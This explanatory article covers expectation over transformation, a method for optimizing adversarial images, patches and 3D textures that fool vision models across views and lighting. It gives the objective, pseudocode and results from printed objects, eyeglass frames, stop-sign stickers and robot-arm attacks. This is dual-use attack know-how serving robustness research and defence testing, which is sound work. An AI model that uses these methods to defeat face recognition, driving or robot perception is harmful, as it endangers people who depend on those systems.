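# Expectation over transformation: optimizing adversarial examples to survive changes of view and lighting

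## Why an adversarial image often stops working when the view changes

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for altering an image, or the surface of an object, to fool a vision model across a range of views and lighting conditions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) gave the method its name. Researchers use it to attack models and to test whether proposed defences work. They developed it because images from earlier attacks that fooled a model in one exact framing often stopped fooling it once the camera moved or someone enlarged the picture slightly.

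### The ordinary attack on a single image

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gives a wrong output while a person still sees the original thing. The alteration, called the perturbation, can be tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), reprints the picture.

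Attackers find such perturbations by optimization. A classifier outputs a probability for each class. In training, engineers adjust the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the true class falls. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image, guided by the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters and gradients. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks more broadly, as attacks with full knowledge of the system, and justifies this strong assumption as a way to test a system against worst-case adversaries. The attacker may aim for any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one chosen class (a targeted attack).

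The attacker also needs a limit, or the easiest solution would be to paste in a picture of something else. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ sets the largest change allowed, usually as the most that any single pixel value may move (the distance written $\|\cdot\|_\infty$). For an original image $x$ and a target class $\hat{y}$, Athalye and Sutskever write the ordinary problem as

$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; \log P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - \hat{x}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

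The usual way to solve it is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient, and moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. Any pixel that has strayed further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit. Then the attacker repeats the whole thing:

$$\hat{x}^{k+1} = \Pi\left(\hat{x}^{k} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign} \nabla \log P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}^{k})\right),$$

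where $\Pi$ is the return to the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several small images. The runs ended at very similar losses, and on that evidence they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier "fast gradient sign" method is the same idea with a single step of full size $\varepsilon$.

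Gradient-based attacks are still in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an attack that computed gradients through the image encoder alone was effective against several current models that take both images and text.

The formula above contains one image in one framing. Nothing in it rewards a perturbation for surviving a tilt of the camera.

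### What a change of view does to a perturbation

A transformation, in this literature, is a function that maps what the optimizer controls to what the model receives. Geometric transformations move the contents of the picture. They include translation, rotation, change of scale, and the perspective distortion of a flat picture when the camera moves around it. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) ranks them by the number of parameters needed to specify one, from two for a translation to eight for a general change of perspective. Photometric transformations, such as brightness, contrast and gamma adjustments, change the pixel values without moving anything.

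Many transformations of both kinds have the form

$$t(x) = Ax + b,$$

with the image $x$ written as one long list of pixel values. For a brightness change, $A$ does nothing and $b$ adds the same amount to every pixel. For a contrast change, $A$ multiplies every value by one factor. For a rotation or a zoom, $A$ is a huge matrix, mostly zeros, each row of which computes a new pixel as a weighted average of a few old ones. Gamma correction raises each value to a power, so it does not fit the form.

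If we add a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$, the model receives $t(x + \delta) = t(x) + A\delta$. A brightness change leaves the perturbation unchanged, a contrast change makes it stronger or weaker, and a rotation moves and blurs it.

Moving an adversarial perturbation can weaken it because its effect comes from many invisible changes adding up. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks behave roughly linearly near a given image. In a purely linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $n$ is about 150,000. If the pattern is displaced until its signs match the weights only by chance, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift drops to around $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, nearly 400 times smaller. Real networks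 are not linear, and neighbouring weights tend to resemble each other, so the real loss should be less drastic than this calculation suggests.

The object in the picture shifts by the same amount, but the model still recognizes it. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* that networks tolerate moved objects because they learn from objects at many positions and scales. This tolerance does not carry over to moved perturbations, which look nothing like objects and which the networks have never trained on.

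Luo and colleagues tested this digitally by cropping or shifting adversarial images before classification. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the model's five best guesses. AlexNet's accuracy was 78.4% on clean images and 0.5% on perturbed ones, but cropping the perturbed images to the object raised it to 78.0%. Every crop or shift restored accuracy to above 70% on all three networks tested.

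These numbers somewhat overstate the benefit of cropping, because Luo and colleagues used the smallest perturbation they could find that caused an error, which leaves no margin for any disturbance. After the crop, a perturbation had to be five to eight times larger to cause an error. With perturbations of a fixed, barely visible strength, cropping recovered 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. They also found that an attack prepared for one particular crop failed when they switched to a different one, but they did not test attacks prepared for many crops at once.

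### Prints that survived the camera

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, got what looks like the opposite result. They printed perturbed images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3, a classifier of the time. To score the outcome they introduced the destruction rate, the fraction of working adversarial images that a transformation undoes:

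$$d = \frac{\text{images right when clean, wrong when perturbed, right again after the transformation}}{\text{images right when clean, wrong when perturbed}} .$$

On randomly chosen images, with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, photography destroyed 12.5% of the adversarial images made with the single-step fast method, 40.4% of those from the basic iterative method, and 72.2% of those from an iterative method that aimed at the class the model ranked least likely. Attacks that were stronger on a screen survived photography less often. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to the iterative methods' finer patterns, which depend on exact relations between pixel values. Picking only images that fooled the model with high confidence did not help the iterative attacks, and the destruction rate for the least-likely-class method rose to 87.5%.

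Kurakin and colleagues' set-up explains much of the apparent conflict with Luo and colleagues. They held the camera roughly straight at the page, in normal indoor light. They also printed QR codes in the corners of each sheet, which their software used to warp every photograph back into a square of the original size before classification. This removed most of the geometric distortion, leaving the effects of printing, blur, noise and lighting.

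In separate digital tests, changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, as one would expect if $A$ leaves the pattern in place. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80–90% for iterative methods. The noise result doesn't fit the simple explanation that examples fail because the perturbation moves, since added noise doesn't move it either. Some of these images were presumably so close to being classified correctly that almost any disturbance would make the classifier get them right.

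### Stop signs at two distances

Road signs don't come with QR codes that could be used to correct a driver's view of them. In July 2017, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues) argued that adversarial examples are not a problem for self-driving cars, because a car sees each sign from many distances and angles as it approaches.

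They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car's passenger window, under varied lighting. The first 100 served to attack YOLO, a detector, meaning a model that both locates and labels the objects in a scene. The last 30 served to attack a traffic-sign classifier. (The classifier had learned from German signs and did not recognize American ones, so the other 150 photographs went into its training set.)

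Lu and colleagues used three attacks on each sign: the fast sign method, a 20-step iterative version of it, and L-BFGS, an older optimizer that balances perturbation size against the loss. They then printed the cropped signs, clean and perturbed, on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances represented a few metres on the road.

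| Perturbation made against | Attack | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | None (clean print) | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Detector | Fast sign | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | None (clean print) | 67% | 30% | – | – |
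| Classifier | Fast sign | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

They stressed the result for the iterative attack on the detector, where the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m. Some of that rise probably comes from a change of sample. The destruction rate covers only signs that YOLO detected when clean, and YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints at 0.5 m but only 28% at 1.5 m. The published percentages fit counts of 21 out of 65 signs at the near distance and 24 out of 28 at the far one. The far set holds the signs that are easiest to detect, and if all 28 were among the 65, their destruction rate at 0.5 m could have been anything up to 75%. YOLO detected perturbed signs at about the same low rate at both distances (29% and 27%), while its detection rate for clean signs fell by more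 than half.

One row of the table shows the opposite trend, with the fast sign attack on the classifier working better from further away as destruction fell from 70% to 22%. Lu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation is most effective at some particular distance, which need not be the nearest. They explained that perturbations made against the detector were fine, and a camera with fixed resolution loses fine detail as it backs away, while those made against the classifier were coarser and showed up more clearly from a distance. This seems plausible, but the evidence is thin. With 30 signs, the two percentages correspond to about 14 out of 20 and 2 out of 9. Lu and colleagues also state that they ran all the evaluations with YOLO, so the perturbations in this row were made against one network and tested on another.

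They also fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames a second. The detector labelled one perturbed sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest, and they attributed the two mistakes to ordinary detector error. From such results they argued that a car could simply take a majority vote over recent frames. They allowed perturbations of up to 51 on the 0–255 scale, over three times the largest that Kurakin and colleagues had printed, so small perturbations do not explain the failures. They studied angle much less than distance. Their evidence was one poster, which YOLO labelled a toilet from a single angle at about 20 cm, and they called for a fuller experiment. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), by the same four authors, extended the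 case to another group's stop signs that October.

In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018), rotating an adversarial image by one degree changed its classification from "tennis ball" back to "Labrador retriever". Viewing distance still affects attacks on much newer models. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a camouflage pattern designed to account for camera angle and scale succeeded 78% of the time at 5 m and 56% at 10 m.

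Athalye (2017) published the first reply to Lu and colleagues a week later, in *Robust adversarial inputs*, and agreed that ordinary attacks often fail when the view changes. He showed a picture of a cat that Inception v3 classified as a desktop computer. When he enlarged the picture by a factor of 1.002, the top label went back to "tabby cat". On an image 299 pixels wide, the usual input size for that model, this zoom moves the edges by about a third of a pixel.

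Athalye disputed the inference that because existing attacks failed, all possible attacks would. These experiments optimized every perturbation for a single fixed view, so the failures did not show what optimizing over many views might achieve. Lu and colleagues had left that open, asking "can one construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions?" They expected such examples, if they could be constructed, to be very informative about how networks represent patterns, and thought that otherwise adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

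## The objective: maximizing expected loss over random transformations

Athalye had already made such examples. His reply of July 2017 included a picture of a cat that fooled Inception v3 at every scale he had targeted, even when he let the optimizer change only the cat's pixels. He had optimized it against a classifier that first rescaled its input at random. When he added random rotations, translations, noise and brightness shifts, he got a picture that fooled the classifier under all of those as well.

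Athalye and Sutskever posted a paper on the method a week later. A version from October 2017, with experiments on 3D-printed objects, is by Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, without Sutskever. The same four published the final version in 2018 at ICML, a machine learning conference, still under the title *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*.

### From one view to an average over many

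The attack on a single image maximizes $\log P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x})$. Outside the laboratory the classifier receives $t(\hat{x})$ instead, where $t$ is some transformation that the attacker can't know in advance. EOT treats $t$ as random. The attacker chooses a transformation distribution $T$ (for instance, all rotations of up to 45 degrees either way, equally likely) and maximizes the mean of the old objective over it:

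$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(\hat{x}))\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ stands for the average over transformations drawn from $T$. The same $\hat{x}$ appears in every term of that average, so the attacker has to find a single perturbation for all the views.

Suppose there are only two views, head-on and tilted, and they are equally likely. One perturbation gives the target class a probability of 0.99 head-on and 0.01 when tilted. Another gives it 0.6 in both. An attacker who considers only the head-on view picks the first. An attacker using EOT averages the log-probabilities over both views, which gives $(\log 0.99 + \log 0.01)/2 \approx -2.31$ for the first and $\log 0.6 \approx -0.51$ for the second, and so picks the second. The logarithm heavily penalizes a probability near zero in any one view, but a perturbation that fails in a rare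 view can still have the highest average if it does well enough in common ones.

For an untargeted attack, the attacker maximizes the mean of $-\log P(y \mid t(\hat{x}))$, where $y$ is the true class. This is the classifier's ordinary training loss, averaged over transformations.

### Measuring the change after the transformation

The attacker still needs a perturbation budget. The usual limit compares $\hat{x}$ with the original $x$ directly. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok (2018) instead compared what the classifier receives with and without the perturbation, and limited the average difference:

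$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(\hat{x}), t(x))\right] < \varepsilon ,$$

where $d$ is any chosen measure of distance between two pictures. They call the left-hand side the expected effective distance. Both pictures go through the same $t$, so a rotation turns them both alike, and whatever difference remains comes from the perturbation.

The two ways of measuring give similar results for a slightly rotated photograph, but different results when the attacker controls the surface of an object. A texture is a flat picture that software wraps around a 3D shape, and some parts of it cover a large visible area while others end up in a crease. The number of changed texture pixels is therefore a poor measure of what a viewer would notice.

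The mathematics is simple when the transformation has the form $t(x) = Ax + b$. Write $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ for the perturbation and take squared Euclidean distance for $d$. The constant $b$ cancels, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|t(\hat{x}) - t(x)\|_2^2 = \delta^\top \, \mathbb{E}\left[A^\top A\right] \delta .$$

The matrix in the middle weights each texture pixel by how strongly it appears in the views that $T$ produces. A pixel that appears in no view has weight zero. The attacker can change it freely but gains nothing, because the classifier never receives it.

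Athalye and colleagues did not enforce this limit as a hard boundary. Trimming each pixel on its own works for the ordinary budget, but there is no comparably simple way to find the nearest texture whose average rendering stays within $\varepsilon$. So they subtracted the distance from the objective, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(\hat{x})) - \lambda \,\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(\hat{x})) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\|_2\right].$$

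LAB is a colour space with one coordinate for lightness and two for hue, laid out so that equal distances look roughly equally different to people. Distances between ordinary red, green and blue values don't have this property. (The October 2017 version by Athalye and colleagues squares the LAB distance, so anyone reusing a value of $\lambda$ should check which formula it belongs to.)

Suppose that $\hat{x}$ is the best solution to the penalized problem for some $\lambda$, and that its effective distance is $\delta_0$. Then $\hat{x}$ is also the best solution to the constrained problem with a budget of $\delta_0$, because any other solution with a distance no greater than $\delta_0$ and a higher mean log-probability would have scored better on the penalized objective. But the attacker learns $\delta_0$ only after the optimization, so in practice they have to try several values of $\lambda$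 and look at the results.

Many people who use EOT set a hard limit on changes to the image or texture they modify directly. Athalye himself does this in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, where he limits the change to each pixel of the untransformed image. So the $\varepsilon$ in a published claim may limit changes to the image, the texture or the average rendering, and equal values may not mean equally visible changes.

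### The procedure

No one can average over all rotations or all camera positions exactly. The attacker draws a few at random for each step:

```
x̂ ← x
repeat until the objective stops improving:
    draw transformations t1, ..., tn from T
    objective ← mean over i of [ log P(ŷ | ti(x̂)) − λ · d(ti(x̂), ti(x)) ]
    g ← gradient of the objective with respect to x̂
    x̂ ← x̂ + α · g
    clip every value of x̂ to the valid range, 0 to 1
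return x̂
```

With a hard budget, the attacker drops the $\lambda$ term and also clips each value of $\hat{x}$ to within $\varepsilon$ of its original.

EOT differs most from the single-image attack in the line that computes $g$. The classifier's gradient is with respect to the pixels it received, but the attacker needs the gradient with respect to $\hat{x}$. For $t(x) = Ax + b$, the chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by $A^\top$, which sends the gradient at each received pixel back to the source pixels that it was computed from, in the same proportions. Contributions from the sampled views add up when they push a source pixel in the same direction and cancel when they push it in opposite directions, leaving its value roughly unchanged. Fine patterns that work in only one exact framing tend to cancel in this way.

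Each step can sample just a few transformations because the gradient of a mean equals the mean of the gradients, so the sampled gradient is correct on average.

In his guide, Athalye runs both attacks on a picture of a cat, with "guacamole" as the target. For the ordinary attack, he allowed a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale and took 100 steps. The final loss corresponds to a target probability of about 99%, but the attack failed when he rotated the picture by 22.5 degrees. For EOT, he used a budget of 8 and 300 steps, drawing ten rotations of up to 45 degrees at each step. The final loss corresponds to a target probability of about 99.8%, taken as a geometric mean over the last ten rotations. He described the EOT picture as "super effective" after plotting the target probability of both pictures at 301 angles across the range.

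It demonstrates the code well, but the comparison favours EOT, which had four times the budget and three times as many steps. A fairer test would give the single-view attack the same budget and number of steps.

### Images, patches and surface textures

In the formula, $\hat{x}$ can be anything the attacker controls, not just a whole image, as long as $t$ turns it into an input the model accepts and the attacker can compute how that input changes with $\hat{x}$.

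For a textured object, $t$ places the object in a scene and renders it. The rendering depends on the object's position in a complicated way, but the attacker optimizes only the texture. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, a simple renderer computes $Mx + b$, because every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The matrix $M$ specifies where each part of the texture appears in the image, and $b$ is the background. Athalye and colleagues modified a standard 3D renderer to output the texture coordinates needed for $M$, and then differentiated the matrix multiplication instead of the renderer. They had to recompute $M$ and $b$ for each pose.

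A patch is a small printed picture that an attacker puts somewhere in a scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used the operator $A(p, x, l, t)$, which transforms the patch $p$ and pastes it into the image $x$ at location $l$. Their objective is

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\left[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right],$$

with averages over training images $X$ and locations $L$ as well as transformations. In this formula the image itself is one of the random quantities, so the patch has to work against any background. The basic version has no penalty or budget, since Brown and colleagues weren't trying to hide the patch. For camouflaged patches they added a limit on the distance from a chosen starting picture. When they put a printed patch on a table next to a banana, the classifier VGG16 went from "banana" with 97% confidence to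 "toaster" with 99%.

More recent work has changed the loss and the renderer while keeping the average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player*, designed textures for characters in a shooting game, to hide them from cheating programs that find opponents on the screen with an object detector. They call their version "Expectation over Renderings":

$$\min_{\tau} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(R(M, \tau; \theta)), y)\right].$$

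Here $\tau$ is the texture, $M$ is the shape of the object (not the matrix above), $R$ is a differentiable renderer, and $f$ is the detector. The random variable $\theta$ covers the camera's distance and angle, the lighting and the background. They minimize the loss $\mathcal{L}$ because it is low when the detector misses the player, and they set a hard budget on each texture pixel. In tests in a real game against one such program, the textures succeeded 85.1% of the time on average.

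Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, applied EOT to a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. The model they attacked outputs movements, so there is no target class. Their loss depends mainly on whether the next movement points the gripper at the adversarial object and brings it closer. The texture influences where the robot goes, and therefore what its camera sees, so a distribution $T$ fixed in advance would soon stop matching the real views. They instead drew transformations from short simulated runs of the robot under the current texture, and updated them as the texture changed. *Tex3D* (2026) also uses EOT for object textures, to attack vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions.

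### The 2018 experiments

Athalye and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, all against the same Inception v3 classifier, which has 78.0% accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection. They chose every target class at random. Their measure of success was adversariality, the share of sampled transformations under which the model outputs the target class:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[C(t(\hat{x}), \hat{y})\right],$$

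where $C$ is 1 if the classifier's top class is $\hat{y}$ and 0 otherwise. The optimizer can't use this quantity directly, because a tiny change to $\hat{x}$ nearly always leaves every 0 and 1 as it was and the gradient is zero. The mean log-probability is a smooth substitute. A perturbation can improve on one measure and not on the other, for example by raising the target's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 in views that it has already won.

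They drew each parameter independently and uniformly from the following ranges, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Parameter | Images | Simulated objects | Objects for printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 | – | – |
| Camera distance (renderer's units) | – | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | any | any |
| Translation | anywhere in the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
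| Solid background colour | – | 0.1 to 1.0 per channel | 0.1 to 1.0 per channel |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Error per colour channel, added | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Error per colour channel, multiplied | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

They say the lighting on the simulated objects also varied, but give no range for it. The errors in each colour channel represent the inaccuracy of colour 3D printing, which varied from print to print.

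The results were as follows. For the first two rows, the share of other wrong classes comes from subtracting the published averages from 100%.

| Test | Perturbed examples | Views of each | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 sampled | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Simulated objects | 200 | 100 sampled | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 1 | 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
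| Printed baseball | 1 | 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The experiment used the first thousand images in ImageNet's validation set, each with one random target and the same $\lambda$. The method worked on nearly all of them. Adversariality had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points across images. In the October 2017 version of the paper, which reports the same average, the worst image reached 80.1%.

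The unperturbed images serve as a control. Under the same random transformations, the classifier labelled them correctly only 70.0% of the time, so counting every wrong answer as a success would have credited EOT with some errors that the transformations cause on their own. But the classifier labelled these images as the target class just 0.01% of the time, so almost all of the 96.4% success rate is due to the perturbation. An untargeted attack counts any wrong answer as a success, so anyone who tests one should always report the error rate on transformed clean images next to the result.

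**Simulated objects.** For the second experiment, they took ten 3D models (a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi) and optimized a texture for each of 20 random targets per model. The standard deviation of adversariality across textures was 21.7 points. Sampling error from using 100 poses would be only about 4 points for a texture with average adversariality, so most of the spread reflects real differences between textures. The October 2017 version, with five models and 100 textures, reports a similar average of 84.0% and a range from 0% to 100%, which means at least one texture never produced its target class in the poses tested.

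They tried only four values of $\lambda$ for each pair of model and target, so they may have given up early on the hard cases. They write that they kept the smallest $\lambda$ that gave over 90% adversariality on 100 fresh transformations. But in the formula above, a smaller $\lambda$ permits a larger perturbation, so this rule would select the most conspicuous texture that worked. They probably meant the largest $\lambda$, or the smallest perturbation.

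The published perturbation sizes are hard to use. For the images, the average distance per pixel is $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ in both versions, but it is in red, green and blue values in the October version and in LAB in the 2018 version. For the simulated objects, it rose from $6.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5.9 \times 10^{-3}$ between versions, while adversariality hardly changed. Athalye and colleagues say that textures usually need larger perturbations than flat images, and more generally that a wider distribution needs a larger perturbation. They describe many of their examples as imperceptible and others as noticeably altered but still recognizable. They report no test of this with human viewers.

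The third experiment used two printed objects, a turtle with the target label "rifle" and a baseball with the target label "espresso". Unperturbed prints of both served as a control, and the classifier labelled them correctly every time. When it did not give a perturbed object the target label, it often chose a related one. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the classifier often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery".

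LabSix, the group to which all four authors belonged, claimed more in its publicity than these numbers support. Its announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), says the turtle is classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso "at every angle". The classifier did not label the turtle a rifle in 18 of 100 photographs, or the baseball an espresso in 41 of 100.

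### One classifier and two printed objects

The experiments show that a single perturbation can fool a classifier over a wide range of views, which Lu and colleagues had left open in 2017. They are less informative about how often this works on real objects. Athalye and colleagues took the photographs while walking around the objects and moving them up and down, and explicitly don't call these viewpoints random, so another photographer might have got different percentages from the same turtle. Even if the photographs had been independent random draws, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 73% to 88% for the turtle and from 49% to 68% for the baseball.

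Two objects are also too few to show whether 82% or 59% is more typical. The paper gives no simulated scores for these two textures, so we can't tell how much printing and photography lowered the results. The baseball's texture may have been mediocre before it was printed.

The 2018 experiments covered a narrow range of distances. The camera distance used to optimize the objects varied by a factor of 1.2, and the scale of the flat images by about 1.6, while Lu and colleagues' two camera distances had differed by a factor of three. The turtle is strong evidence that an adversarial object can survive changes of angle, but weak evidence that it can survive changes of distance. It also fooled a classifier, whereas most of Lu and colleagues' evidence concerned a detector.

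All three experiments were white-box attacks on one classifier, so they don't show whether a different network would also classify the turtle as a rifle. Brown and colleagues addressed this by optimizing a patch against several classifiers together, and they tested some patches on a classifier left out of the optimization. They also tried a printed patch on a phone app whose model they didn't know. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

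Lee and colleagues' robot experiments fill several of these gaps. Their starting distances ranged from 25 to 80 cm. In simulation, a texture optimized against one network drew the robot to the adversarial object in 79% of runs with that network, and in 57% to 71% of runs with three networks not used in the optimization. For the physical tests, they printed a cube and a cylinder and ran 30 trials with each object in each of two settings, using fixed combinations of five gripper starting positions and six object positions. The robot went to the adversarial object in 50% to 73% of these trials, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. Thirty trials is still a small number, but the matching simulated scores let readers see how much less often the attack worked in the real world.

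*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes transfer between models as the most critical hurdle for physical attacks, now that better renderers have largely closed the gap between simulated and real views.

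## Sampled transformations compared with sets of real photographs

EOT draws new random transformations at every step of the optimization. An attacker could instead photograph the real object many times and optimize one perturbation over all the photographs. Or they could choose a grid of synthetic views in advance, such as five zoom levels, and reuse it at every step. Researchers have tried all three, and the attacks based on photographs came first.

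### Eyeglass frames fitted to photographs of a face

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face recognition networks misidentify the wearer. They took 30 to 50 photographs of each wearer without the frames. Software then drew the frames onto every photograph, and gradient descent adjusted a single colour pattern $r$ to work on all of them. To make the network recognize the wearer as some other person $c_t$, they minimized

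$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell(x + r, c_t) + \kappa_1 \, TV(r) + \kappa_2 \, NPS(r),$$

where $X$ is the set of photographs and $\ell$ is the network's loss for the class $c_t$. $TV$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low gives a smooth pattern, which a camera captures more reliably. $NPS$, the non-printability score, is high when the pattern contains colours that the printer can't produce.

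Photographs contain real variation that is hard to simulate, such as changes of expression and the way light falls on a face. But these photographs showed a bare face, so they didn't capture how a printer and a camera change the pattern. Sharif and colleagues found that printing and scanning changed the pixels of a perturbation by 22.9 on average, while their digital, invisible whole-face perturbations changed pixels by only 1.7. The two penalty terms partly make up for the missing information. Sharif and colleagues also photographed a printed colour palette and used it to correct the colours they sent to the printer.

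Because frames also slip on the nose, Sharif and colleagues randomly moved them by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step. This is the same kind of sampling that EOT uses, but over a very small range, and they published it the year before EOT.

Three of the authors wore the printed frames in front of two networks. When they tried only to avoid recognition, they succeeded in at least 97% of photographs in five of the six combinations of wearer and network. In the sixth, the wearer never succeeded with the standard frames but reached 80% with larger ones. Impersonating a randomly chosen person was less reliable, with success rates of 100% in two of the six cases, about 88% in two, and about 16% in the other two.

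All the photographs came from one windowless room, where the wearer stayed at a fixed distance from the camera and changed pose only slightly. Software also aligned the faces to a standard position before the networks received them, much as Kurakin and colleagues' software had straightened their printed pages. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on a street camera would have to tolerate more variation. A perturbation fitted to a set of photographs can easily overfit to the conditions of those photographs, and testing it on photographs from the same room won't reveal this.

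The frames cost about 22 cents to print. With 30 photographs, each optimization step took 53 seconds on a laptop, so 300 steps took more than four hours. Those steps used 9,000 passes through the network, all on the same 30 photographs apart from small random movements. Athalye's EOT demonstration with the cat and the guacamole used 3,000 passes, each on a new random rotation.

Later attacks on face recognition have moved towards synthetic views. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, kept the eyeglasses but trained a network to generate them. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes a newer method, Face3DAdv, which reconstructs a face in 3D and renders it under different viewpoints and lighting. It samples the most critical transformations more often.

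### Stickers on a stop sign

Road signs are a harder target than a face in a windowless room, because a car approaches them from far away and at changing angles. In the same month as the first EOT paper, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, introduced an attack on them called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. They took 34 photographs of signs at various distances and angles and in varied lighting, cropped each one to the sign, and resized it. Their objective was

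$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \,\|M \cdot \delta\|_p + NPS(M \cdot \delta) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} J(f(x_i + M \cdot \delta), y^*).$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $k$ photographs, $J$ is the loss for the target class $y^*$, and $NPS$ is the printability score from the eyeglass attack. The mask $M$ is a grid of zeros and ones that confines the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign. Evtimov and colleagues shaped the mask like graffiti or abstract art so that passers-by would mistake the stickers for vandalism.

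Unlike EOT, this formula does not account for how the perturbation changes with the view. When a camera moves, the perturbation moves and blurs along with the sign, an effect represented by the term $A\delta$ in $t(x + \delta) = t(x) + A\delta$. The photographs provide many real versions of $t(x)$, but the formula adds the perturbation to the same pixels in each one, as if $A$ never changed. This is reasonable only if the cropping and resizing put the sign in nearly the same place every time.

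The final version, which the same group published in 2018 with Eykholt as first author, replaces the last term with

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\left[J(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)), y^*)\right].$$

The distribution $X^V$ mixes real photographs with synthetic variants made by random cropping, brightness changes and geometric distortions. The alignment function $T_i$ moves the pattern in the same way as the sign in picture $i$. Eykholt and colleagues explained that synthetic transformations alone, as in EOT, can miss subtle physical effects.

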